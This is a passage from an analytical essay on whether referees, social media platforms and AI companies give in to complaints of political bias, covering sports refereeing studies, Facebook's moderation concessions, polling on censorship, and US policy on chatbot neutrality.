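*The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football* (Nevill, Balmer and Williams, 2002) reports an experiment in which 40 qualified English referees judged video of 47 incidents from a match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. Twenty-two of them heard the crowd and 18 watched in silence. Those who heard the crowd called an average of 12.5 fouls against Liverpool, 15.5% fewer than the 14.8 called by the silent group, and were more often uncertain. The noise had no significant effect on the number of fouls they called against Leicester, so it apparently made them reluctant to penalise the home side rather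 than harsher on the visitors. Experienced referees were no less susceptible. However, the reduction in fouls against Liverpool only just reached statistical significance, and every clip came from the same match.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a larger test, because professional teams played in empty stadiums. Researchers including James Reade and Carl Singleton at the University of Reading found that football referees gave away teams fewer yellow cards when there was no crowd. Guérette's (2025) doctoral thesis on social pressure and sports officials, *L'influence des forces sociales sur la prise de décision des arbitres sportifs*, reports a similar result for ice hockey. Referees in North America's National Hockey League normally gave the home team fewer penalties than the visitors, but the difference disappeared without spectators.

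Other evidence suggests that crowds are not the main source of pressure on referees. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024) covers ten seasons of Europe's five leading football leagues and looks at games in which one team led by a single goal after 90 minutes, when more stoppage time helps the team that is behind. Referees added about 13 seconds more when the home team was losing than when it was winning, and this gap was just as large in empty stadiums. The most successful third of clubs benefited more than twice as much as the rest, and the weakest clubs gained nothing when they hosted top teams.

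Békés and colleagues conclude that referees respond to influential clubs, which have famous players and managers and staff who look after the referee all day. They found no sign that referees who favoured these clubs had better careers. They are also wary of evidence from yellow cards, because a change in cards may reflect a change in players' behaviour. *The effect of social pressure when judging favorites and underdogs*, a study of 62,923 matches, found that crowd pressure does affect referees, but leads them to favour strong home teams more than weak ones.

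If Békés and colleagues are right, a company may respond less to the number of complaints than to what the people complaining could do to it. In the model, if the company gave each complaint from the right twice the weight of one from the left, the chatbot would move to +1/3 even if both sides were equally ready to complain. A government that buys AI systems is more like a top club than a noisy crowd, because it can withdraw its contracts. Roose suggests in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that AI companies facing that loss may find it easier to give in than to fight.

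The closest test of Bond's analogy comes from baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if he judges that the pitch crossed the strike zone, which hurts the batter's team. Players and coaches argue about these calls, and umpires eject those who become abusive. Guérette and two colleagues studied 1,204 ejections between 2010 and 2019 and 153,255 pitches from those games. Cameras had recorded where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare umpires' calls on similar pitches to the two teams.

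Before an ejection for abuse about the strike zone, the odds of a called strike were 48% higher for the complaining team's batters than for their opponents. After the ejection, they were 16% lower. The umpires had therefore overcorrected and begun to favour the team that complained. Ejections for abuse about other decisions or for aggression toward opponents had no clear effect on strike calls. It also made no difference how important the ejected player was to his team, which suggests that umpires weren't trying to compensate the team for losing him.

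Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway. People lose their tempers after a run of bad calls, and such runs tend to end by themselves. That explains a return to equal treatment but not the advantage that followed. The advantage was small. Before adjusting for pitch location, umpires called strikes on 33.5% of the complaining team's pitches after the ejection and 33.7% of the other team's. It is also unclear whether unjustified complaints would work as well. Guérette said that shouting at a perfectly impartial umpire "could produce completely different results" (Dolan, 2024, *Scientists find verbal abuse influences umpire decisions in Major League Baseball*).

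Referees may also make unfair decisions because they want to be fair. *Inequity Aversion in Subjective Evaluations* (Morabito and Scoppa, 2024) analysed about 21,400 football matches and found that once referees had awarded a team a penalty, they were less likely to award it another and more likely to award one to its opponents. After Bologna played Juventus in August 2023, Bologna's team manager asked the referee why he had not given Bologna a penalty. The referee answered that he had earlier refused one to Juventus.

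Morabito and Scoppa explain this with a model in which a referee is worse off by *φ* if he makes a wrong decision and by *θ* if he leaves the teams unequally treated. He awards a first penalty only if he thinks the probability that it is deserved is above (*φ* + *θ*)/(2*φ*). If the other team then has a claim, the threshold falls to (*φ* − *θ*)/(2*φ*). With *φ* at 1 and *θ* at 0.2, he needs to be 60% sure to award the first penalty but only 40% sure to award the second, so he will award some penalties that he thinks are probably undeserved.

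An AI company that kept count of its concessions could make the same mistake. After fixing an answer that had treated the left unfairly, it might look for something to give the right and so accept a weak complaint from that side. Unlike referees, companies can take weeks to investigate a complaint, so the confusion that crowd noise caused in Nevill and colleagues' experiment should be less of a problem. But more time doesn't remove the fear of an influential customer or the wish to look fair.

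### Why a company should still listen

The baseball study also supports a reply to the charge that seeking everyone's trust rewards complaining, because the teams that complained had been getting worse calls. A side that a chatbot disfavours should likewise complain more than the other side. If it kept quiet for fear of seeming to pressure the company into favouring it, the company would lose useful information.

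The model shows why counting complaints cannot settle whether they are justified. If a company receives two complaints from the right for every one from the left, its chatbot could have a slant of −1/3, with both sides equally ready to complain, or it could be at the midpoint, with the right twice as ready to complain. Adjusting the chatbot until both sides complained equally often would bring it to the midpoint in the first case but push it to +1/3 in the second.

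Evidence that people are complaining tactically doesn't settle whether their complaint is justified either. Bond could have had both a strategy and a genuine grievance. According to WORLD's *Pattern of protection* (1996), 55% of journalists who followed the 1992 campaign thought the coverage had damaged Bush's candidacy. WORLD calls this an admission of bias toward Clinton, but accurate reports about a weak economy would also have damaged Bush. An earlier Los Angeles Times study found that most journalists held liberal views, but a scholar who worked on it said these had not swayed coverage "in any definitive way". The complaint about chatbots has firmer support. The New Republic regards the conservative campaign against chatbots as a pressure tactic, but accepts that they lean left by the available measures.

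A company could try to protect itself by ignoring complaints, but it would then keep whatever slant its chatbot already had. Nobody chose that slant because it was fair, and employees who share it may be slow to notice it. Discounting complaints from the side that seems to complain more tactically is risky too. If both sides were equally ready to complain and the company counted only half the complaints from the right, it would move the chatbot to −1/3, the same error as giving in to the louder side but in the opposite direction.

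### Telling a correction from a reward

To tell whether a change is justified or just rewards the loudest complaints, a company needs evidence that doesn't depend on how many people complained or how powerful they are. Political answers can't be checked against a camera record as an umpire's decisions can, but some complaints are specific enough to test. If users say that a chatbot writes jokes about one party's candidate but refuses to write them about the other's, a reviewer who doesn't know who complained can try both requests. A complaint that the chatbot is "woke" or "right-wing" can't be tested until somebody supplies examples.

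A justified correction should also apply to both sides. The company should be willing to make the same change if the other side made the equivalent complaint, and it should look for the same fault on subjects nobody has complained about. If a chatbot leaves out conservative arguments about the death penalty, it may also leave out liberal ones about school vouchers. A company that fixes only the first is probably responding to the complaint more than to the fault. On factual questions, the change must not make the answers less accurate, no matter how many people it would please.

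The size of the change also matters. A company that finds a gap in how its chatbot treats the two sides should stop adjusting the chatbot when the gap closes, even if the complaints continue. The umpires went too far by this standard. Timing is weaker evidence, since a company may fix a real fault the day after a politician's threat. A company deserves more suspicion if it changes its chatbot after a threat although its own tests had found nothing wrong, or if it keeps moving the answers in the same direction after the tests come out even.

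## What happened when social media companies answered complaints of bias?

Conservatives accused social media companies of silencing them long before anyone complained about chatbots. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, has the longest record of responding. For almost nine years it changed its staff, rules and procedures after complaints about its content moderation (deciding which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people). That record is a test of whether a company that wants everyone's trust gives way to the side that complains, and whether it then gains that side's trust.

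### Trending Topics

In 2016 Facebook employed contractors to edit Trending Topics, a list of articles popular on the site. That May, the website Gizmodo reported that two anonymous former contractors had accused the team of routinely removing articles from right-wing sources. Other former contractors denied it. *False Accusation* (Barrett and Sims, 2021) describes Facebook's response. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited conservative commentators, including Glenn Beck and Tucker Carlson, to a conciliatory meeting. An internal investigation found no concerted effort to suppress conservative views, though it could not rule out "isolated improper actions or unintentional bias". Facebook fired the team anyway and eventually closed the feature.

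The company had therefore punished everyone involved without establishing that anyone had done anything wrong. People who already believed the accusation may have seen the firings as an admission of guilt. In October 2020, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee were still citing Gizmodo's article in a report on censorship by technology companies.

Conservatives had some reason to be suspicious. In the 2020 election cycle, 92% of political contributions from Facebook went to Democrats. Barrett and Sims reply that contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines make most routine moderation decisions, and are unlikely to care much about American politics. But those contractors apply rules that employees in California write, so their indifference only partly answers the suspicion.

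### The Kyl audit

In 2018 Facebook asked Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator from Arizona, and his law firm to look into conservatives' concerns. *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) describes interviews with about 133 conservative organisations, individuals and lawmakers. The interviewees complained about how Facebook ranked posts, what its rules prohibited, how it enforced them, and how it handled advertisements. Many also thought the employees behind these decisions were biased. Some gave examples, such as when Facebook mistakenly removed passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence.

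Kyl gave more weight to concerns backed by documented examples, but he did not test whether Facebook treated similar liberal and conservative posts differently. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether moderators' mistakes came from bias or carelessness. His report provides good evidence of what conservatives believed and of some particular mistakes, but very little evidence about whether Facebook was biased overall.

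Some of the resulting changes were sensible. Facebook's ban on shocking advertisements used to cover any picture of medical tubes attached to a person, so Facebook rejected pro-life advertisements about babies who survived premature birth. It later narrowed the ban to pictures of visible pain, distress, blood or bruising. The complaint about this ban was specific enough to check, and the new rule would equally help a public healthcare campaign that wanted to show a hospital patient. Facebook also introduced appeals for most kinds of removed posts and began telling users why a post appeared in their feeds.

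Facebook received little thanks for these changes. Senator Josh Hawley called the exercise "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019). National Center's *Conservatives Condemn Facebook Report Clearing Itself of Censorship Concerns* (2019) lists one of the group's directors among dozens of conservative leaders who condemned the audit, although Kyl's team had interviewed the organisation. On the left, the campaign group MediaJustice objected in *Facebook report on anti conservative bias promotes false narrative* that Kyl had produced no evidence of actual bias. Kyl thought Facebook might never be able to satisfy its critics on the right, according to The Washington Times (2019).

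Hawley also proposed that Facebook give a trusted outsider access to its algorithm, internal documents and moderation procedures, and then publish the results. An audit like that could have shown whether the company was biased, which a report on how conservatives felt could not do.

### Decisions weighed by their partisan effect

Facebook also made concessions that it did not announce. Journalists, some working from leaked documents, reported these concessions, and Barrett and Sims collect several of their accounts.

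After the 2016 election, Facebook employees looked for pages that had spread false news during the campaign and found dozens, most of them right-leaning. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who ran the company's Washington office, reportedly warned that removing them all would affect conservatives disproportionately. Facebook took down a few of the worst and left most of the others in place to avoid angering Republicans.

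Kaplan reportedly raised a similar concern in late 2017 and 2018, when Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers. An internal analysis confirmed that the change would hurt conservative publishers more than others, and the company adjusted it to reduce the difference. Several of Kyl's interviewees, who didn't know about the adjustment, still complained that the change had reduced the reach of conservative news more than liberal news.

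In August 2020 NBC News reported that Facebook employees and executives had deleted "strikes" against conservative pages over the previous six months, hoping to avoid further backlash. Strikes could restrict the reach or advertising income of a page that repeatedly posted misinformation. The pages that benefited reportedly included those of the news site Breitbart and the video producer Prager University.

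Kaplan's colleagues say he was only predicting how conservatives would react and insisting on clear grounds for each decision, which is useful in a company where almost everyone supports the other party. If a rule affects one party much more than the other, that is a good reason to check the rule for mistakes, but it doesn't justify exempting pages that have broken it. The deleted strikes look like such exemptions. If the reports are right, the deletions are some of the clearest evidence for the charge that complaints influenced enforcement, because the motive was fear of more complaints, not doubt about the penalties.

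### Why unequal outcomes are weak evidence of bias

Equalising a rule's effects makes sense if both sides break the rule equally often. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. The researchers first studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend pro-Trump users as pro-Biden users, according to Slashdot's summary, *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But the pro-Trump users had shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites. The researchers found similar sharing patterns in other data covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

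An invented example shows why suspensions alone can't establish bias. Suppose 20% of the right's users and 5% of the left's repeatedly share links from low-quality sites, and a platform suspends 90% of such users whatever their politics. It will suspend 18% of the right's users and 4.5% of the left's. Now suppose 20% of users on both sides share such links, and the platform suspends 90% of the offenders on the right but only 22.5% of those on the left. It will again suspend 18% and 4.5%, so someone who sees only those two figures can't tell whether the platform is neutral or biased.

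The example also shows the danger of aiming for equal outcomes. If the neutral platform tried to look fair to the right by suspending only 4.5% of users on each side, it would become biased against the left, because an offender on the left would face a 90% chance of suspension and an offender on the right a 22.5% chance.

Conservatives can object that if liberal academics and journalists decide what counts as misinformation, a finding that conservatives share more of it may only reflect the judges' politics. A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason anticipated this objection when discussing the study, and many earlier studies are open to it. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings of news sites by groups of laypeople with equal numbers from each party, and by panels made up only of Republicans. The difference in sharing remained. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans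 are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar imbalance in Community Notes, the system in which users of X add corrections to posts.

According to MIT Sloan (2024), these results suggest that differences in sharing could explain the extra suspensions, so the suspensions are not evidence of biased policies. The results do not prove that Twitter was fair, since it might still have treated some conservatives more harshly than liberals who behaved the same way. The choice of rules can also be partisan, even if a platform applies them consistently. If a platform polices low-quality news but ignores some other fault that is more common on the left, conservatives may reasonably object to its priorities. Evidence about suspensions and link-sharing can't settle which faults a platform ought to police.

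### The NYU report and its critics

*False Accusation*, a report by Barrett and Sims for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concludes that the claim that social media companies are hostile to conservatives is "a falsehood with no reliable evidence to support it". It finds other explanations for most of the best-known examples. In 2018, for instance, Republicans accused Twitter of hiding their politicians when users typed names into its search box. Twitter said a technical fault had affected about 600,000 accounts, including those of some Democrats, and fixed it within 24 hours.

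They also point to how well conservatives did on Facebook. In the two months before the 2020 election, posts on Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's pages attracted a combined 307 million likes, comments and shares, and Trump's page accounted for 87% of them. This makes it hard to believe that Facebook was effectively silencing him. It is much weaker evidence on whether Facebook was biased, because nobody knows how many people his posts would have reached under different rules.

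Conservatives answered that the report claims more than its evidence supports. Turley (2021), in *The NYU Study*, calls it "largely conclusory" and notes that, by its own account, it lacked hard data. Other critics objected that Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, had funded it. One of its authors stood by the report, according to Mediaite's *NYU Responds to Conservative Uproar Over Report*.

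Turley has a point. Barrett and Sims acknowledge that no study definitively assesses the claim of bias, so they could justifiably call it unproven, but calling it a falsehood requires evidence that the companies did not discriminate. Only the companies had the data to show that. The objection to Newmark's money is weaker, since it is a reason to check the report's evidence but doesn't show that any of it is wrong.

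The report is least convincing about the *New York Post*'s October 2020 story on the business dealings of Biden's son Hunter. Facebook limited the story's reach and Twitter blocked links to it, less than three weeks before the election. Barrett and Sims think the decisions were reasonable but poorly explained. Twitter cited one policy to justify the block, abandoned that policy under criticism, and then gave another justification. A conservative could fairly ask whether the companies would have been as cautious about a damaging story on Trump's family.

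The two sides agreed on one remedy. Barrett and Sims urged the companies to give researchers detailed data on what they removed and which rule each post had broken. Hawley had asked Facebook for something similar in 2019.

### Requests from the Biden administration

Democrats as well as Republicans put pressure on the platforms. During the Covid-19 pandemic, White House officials under Biden urged them, publicly and in private, to do more about vaccine misinformation. The Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued a health advisory encouraging them to stop it from spreading, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent them examples of posts it considered false. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency also contacted platforms about election misinformation before the 2020 election, when Trump was president, and before the 2022 election.

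Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had pressured platforms into censoring speech that the First Amendment protects. A federal appeals court agreed that some officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the companies. In June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a particular official would soon cause a particular platform to restrict a plaintiff's speech. They could not, partly because the platforms had begun restricting the plaintiffs' posts about Covid before most of the government communications they challenged.

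The majority accepted that officials had "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". It also found that the companies had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment. Calvert (2024) points out in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri* that the justices never decided whether the Biden administration's officials had broken the law.

The case continued under Trump, whose Justice Department agreed in March 2026 to a court order that prohibits the Surgeon General and two other agencies from coercing platforms to remove content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The government did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement is weak evidence about what happened under Biden, because the administration that signed it already sympathised with the plaintiffs.

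These requests also fit the charge that the companies gave in to complaints, though they pushed the companies to remove more. Officials could regulate the companies, so their requests may have counted for more than complaints from angry users, much as top football clubs seem to sway referees more than crowds do. Zuckerberg later said he regretted giving in to officials' requests. He said Meta would stop limiting a post's reach while fact-checkers were still assessing it, as part of what Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes as a kind of apology.

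### The end of fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. PolitiFact, one of the fact-checkers, explains in *Meta ending third party fact checking partnership* that the organisations chose which posts to check and rated their accuracy by their own editorial standards. Meta then showed posts rated false or misleading to fewer people. Meta replaced this programme with notes written by users.

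Conservatives had long accused the fact-checkers of leaning left. Several of Kyl's interviewees said so in 2018 and 2019. By then, Facebook had accepted fact-checkers from two conservative publications, the *Weekly Standard* and the *Daily Caller*. Zuckerberg now agreed with the critics, speaking of political bias in the programme and saying it had "destroyed more trust than it created", according to City AM's *Zuckerberg’s Meta drops fact checking filters in return to ‘free speech’*.

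He was defending a concession with a version of the argument from trust. He may have been right that conservatives distrusted the programme, but their distrust could have come from biased verdicts or from accurate ones they disliked. A higher rate of penalties for conservatives would not show which, for the same reasons that apply to Twitter's suspensions. Meta could have looked for better evidence by asking politically balanced panels to judge a sample of the verdicts.

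Public opinion had moved slightly in Meta's direction. In a Pew survey reported in The Washington Stand's *Online Censorship Losing Public Support* (2025), 60% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, down from 65% in 2023. But that was still a clear majority, so it would be hard to explain the change as a response to the public as a whole. Politics offers a simpler explanation. Kaplan, by then Meta's head of global affairs, mentioned the new president and administration when he explained the timing. Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, reported that Meta's executives had been trying to repair their relations with conservatives since the election, and that Trump and his allies were pleased. (Three months later, Meta complained of a leftward lean in AI models when it announced its own Llama 4.)

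### Did the concessions buy trust?

The concession of January 2025 won some approval from Republican politicians. The best long-running measure of public opinion is a question Pew has asked since 2018 about how likely it is that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable.

In 2018, two years after Facebook fired the Trending Topics team, 85% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that social media platforms censor political views, according to Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018). Both figures include independents who lean toward the party. By 2020, after the Kyl audit and most of the reported private concessions, the share had risen to 90% among Republicans and fallen to 59% among Democrats, according to Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor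 political viewpoints* (2020). The gap between the parties had grown from 23 points to 31.

The overall share rose from 73% in 2020 to 83% in 2024, the latest figure available, according to MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something*. PR Daily's *By the Numbers* reports that belief in censorship had recently grown among both Republicans and Democrats. These figures are therefore no evidence that Facebook's concessions before 2025 reassured conservatives.

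However, the series can't prove that the concessions failed. Pew asked about social media companies in general, and during these years Twitter banned Trump (January 2021) and Elon Musk bought the company (2022). Politicians also kept making accusations of bias, which may have raised distrust whatever Facebook did. Republican distrust might have risen even further without the concessions, but there is no comparable group of Americans who lived through the same events without them. Republican distrust also had little room to rise from 85%.

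Pew's question also doesn't specify whose views the companies censor. In a HuffPost/YouGov poll from October 2020, which Barrett and Sims cite, 72% of Republicans thought platforms had a liberal bias. Among Democrats, 39% thought platforms were neutral, 16% saw a conservative bias and 10% saw a liberal one. So some of the Democrats who told Pew that platforms censor people may have been thinking of censorship of the left.

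Evidence from after January 2025 comes from different survey questions. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans in June 2026 thought social media companies had too much political power. Two years earlier, 78% thought so, including 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. By 2026 the parties largely agreed, according to the local news report *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). If that means similar shares of each party held this view, the share must have fallen more among Republicans.

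We would expect this if Meta's concession had worked, but also if Republicans worried less about powerful companies once those companies were courting a Republican president. People can also think a company is less powerful without thinking it is more honest. A separate Pew report, *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (St. Aubin, 2026), found that substantial shares of Americans still believed social media companies intentionally keep news from the public.

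## Are AI companies moving toward the side that complains most?

In 2025 American conservatives who complained about chatbots gained much more influence than liberals who did, because a Republican president took control of the federal agencies that buy and regulate AI. Meta and OpenAI have since reported less political slant in their models. If the models have moved, the available tests suggest that they moved from the left toward the middle but are still left of it. The tests can't show how much of any movement was a response to complaints.

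### Missouri's letters and Trump's order

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test that asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last, and another refused to answer. Bailey suggested that companies might be deceiving consumers if they advertised neutral chatbots but supplied answers like these, and he demanded internal records.

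Part of this complaint could be tested by asking the chatbots for other rankings, including some that would probably put a Democratic president last, and checking whether they were equally willing to give them. But Bailey treated the rankings themselves as signs of deception, which makes sense only if there is a correct ranking. An even-handed chatbot would probably decline to rank the presidents and describe each one's record instead, but Bailey objected to a refusal too.

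About two weeks later, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) calls the first "truth-seeking". A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

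That last exception makes the order less strict than its title suggests. A vendor can comply by disclosing its standing instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. Read literally, the order would allow an agency to buy an openly partisan chatbot whose developer described its politics. The word "intentionally" also narrows the order. If a model unintentionally leans left because of the texts it learned from, the developer may have complied with the second principle without removing the slant.

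The administration has a good case for setting conditions on the AI it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain tax rules serves people of both parties, and the models on sale leaned left by most measures. Trump also told officials to leave vendors room for different approaches. Three digital rights groups that strongly oppose other parts of the administration's AI policy accept that the order may well be lawful as a rule for government purchases (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, 2026).

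The order is less fair in its examples. It names only one side's dogmas, and it describes DEI in AI as including the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A user might need an accurate explanation of any of these, and the order does not distinguish between explaining a concept and endorsing it. A vendor worried about its contract could shorten explanations that a conservative official might dislike, but it would have no similar reason to worry about its explanations of right-wing ideas. Trump was no more balanced when he signed the order, saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

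The order's examples of faulty models are more persuasive. One model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but accepted the same request for people of other races, which is clearly unequal treatment. Another changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders. The second description fits Gemini, and Google suspended its ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024 after widespread ridicule, well over a year before the order. In that case, complaints led to a justified correction without any threat to Google's contracts.

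### What vendors must supply

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them how to carry out the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, restates the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". The memorandum's wording of the neutrality rule therefore does not single out one side, although the order still does.

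OMB sets a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor and a longer list that they may request if the planned use calls for it.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
| A summary of the model, the system or its data | Standing instructions, content filters, and training steps that affect accuracy |
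| Guides for users | Details of training done abroad, and of changes made to satisfy state or foreign rules |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Tools for adjusting the model, comparing answers and tracing sources |

So the rules guarantee a channel for complaints but leave evidence about bias optional. An agency could receive fifty reports that a chatbot was biased and have no test results to compare them with. If the employees who filed them came mostly from one party, the agency would have no good way to tell whether the chatbot was slanted or one side was quicker to complain. OMB's optional list does include a suitable test, in which a vendor gives the model matching political requests from each side.

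Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a vendor can choose questions on which its model does well. But it also keeps officials from writing the test, which is an advantage when the customer is a government with political aims.

Agencies should make payment conditional on meeting the relevant requirements, and they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor must then pay to remove its system. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

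### The FTC proposal

Trump acknowledged in his order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to the public. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed something close to such regulation. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the federal law against deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, to companies that market AI. In announcing it, the FTC warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort answers to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives."

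The FTC claims that AI companies have led people to expect the best answer a system can give. If a company secretly trains its system to pursue some other aim, customers will rely on answers that are not what they think they are getting. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that, to avoid a charge of deception, the company would have to disclose repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect.

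This concern has some merit. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) calls it a genuine consumer protection concern, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had materially different aims. He supports several parts of the proposal but thinks others depart significantly from the FTC's established approach. The three digital rights groups agree that ordinary deception law may apply if a company promises one thing and secretly builds another.

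The FTC and the groups disagree about a company that made no such promise. The groups argue that no unaltered, accurate model exists for a developer to distort, because every developer must choose what a model learns from and how it should behave. This is the argument that neutrality is impossible, now used against a regulator. Although a single statement can be false, nobody can measure how far a model's whole political outlook departs from the truth. The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

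Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC thinks training a chatbot to avoid discriminating against particular groups could violate the law. Groups critical of this position point out that the FTC's other examples of distortion, such as correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity", are also associated with the left. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

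Several free-market organisations have similar objections, although they share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. *RSI comment on FTC Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), from the R Street Institute, argues that to enforce the policy, officials would have to decide whether each model's answers matched its company's stated ideology. R Street expects later administrations to use this power for their own political ends. The libertarian Cato Institute also urges the FTC to be restrained about its own authority. These objections carry particular weight because they come from groups that might have welcomed an attack on left-leaning AI.

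The proposal could also discourage companies from promising even-handedness. A company that says it treats both parties fairly creates an expectation that the FTC can enforce, while one that sells an openly conservative or progressive chatbot has already disclosed its aims. If the company promising fairness protected itself with constant warnings about ideology, it might lose trust that its answers deserved. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT leaned against their party made it less persuasive, though a general warning had no effect.

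For now, the proposal has little legal force. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a policy statement as the least binding tool the FTC has, and a draft as weaker still. Only one of the FTC's examples is real, and it concerns a company that exaggerated its chatbot's ability to replace customer service staff. The FTC took public comments until 31 July 2026. The proposal could influence companies even if the FTC never adopts it, because an FTC investigation is expensive and a company might change its chatbot to avoid one.

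### Complaints from the left

Democrats and left-wing campaigners have complained as well. In July 2025 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of leading AI companies urging them to resist Trump's order, which he considered unconstitutional. He feared that the administration would use its buying power to push chatbots toward its own views. Markey wanted the companies to leave their models alone. That would not have moved the models' answers further left, but it would have kept any existing slant, which helps explain why a conservative might not see his complaint as a neutral defence of free speech.

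QuitGPT, the left-wing boycott of ChatGPT, is even less suited to changing a model's answers. One of the campaign's main grievances was a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made to a pro-Trump political group. OpenAI could not meet that objection by making ChatGPT more liberal. But if liberal users left over the donation and OpenAI trained the model on feedback from those who remained, its answers might drift right without anyone intending it.

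Fears of a tilt to the right are best supported for Grok. The digital rights groups say that after one update it repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and after another it lavished praise on Elon Musk. They argue that Musk or others at his company have altered its answers in ways that customers could not reasonably expect. If so, this is close to what the FTC says it wants to stop, yet the groups report no FTC investigation. But these episodes do not support the charge that companies give in to complaints, because Musk owns the company and can have its chatbot changed without pressure from anyone.

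The left also has some official power, mostly in the states. The FTC accuses Colorado of forcing companies to change their models' output to suit the state's ideological goals, and R Street agrees that the state overstepped. The digital rights groups respond that Colorado has replaced the disputed law. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, covers systems that influence decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and health care. It mostly requires developers to supply documentation and those who use the systems to notify the people affected. It could change how an employer screens applicants, but it would have little effect on how ChatGPT discusses immigration.

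### What did the companies change?

Meta made the most explicit claim about changing a model's politics. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as the previous version, Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok. Llama 4 also refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7%.

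Meta was therefore measuring a change in its own models, which it described as large. The announcement came three months before the Missouri letters and Trump's order, so neither caused it. It also came three months after Meta announced the end of fact-checking in the United States, when its executives were trying to repair relations with conservatives. The choice of Grok, Musk's chatbot, as a comparison fits that effort. A model that matches Grok is fair only if Grok is fair, but the comparison is reassuring to conservatives because Republicans on X tend to prefer Grok.

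Later tests did not support the comparison. In the PARETO survey, liberals liked Llama's default answers more than conservatives did, while the two sides rated Grok's almost equally. Anthropic's test in November 2025 also rated Llama 4 far below Grok for even-handedness. These tests measured different things from Meta's, so they don't prove Meta's figures were wrong, but they suggest that Llama 4 had not swung to the right, whatever Meta's motive for adjusting it.

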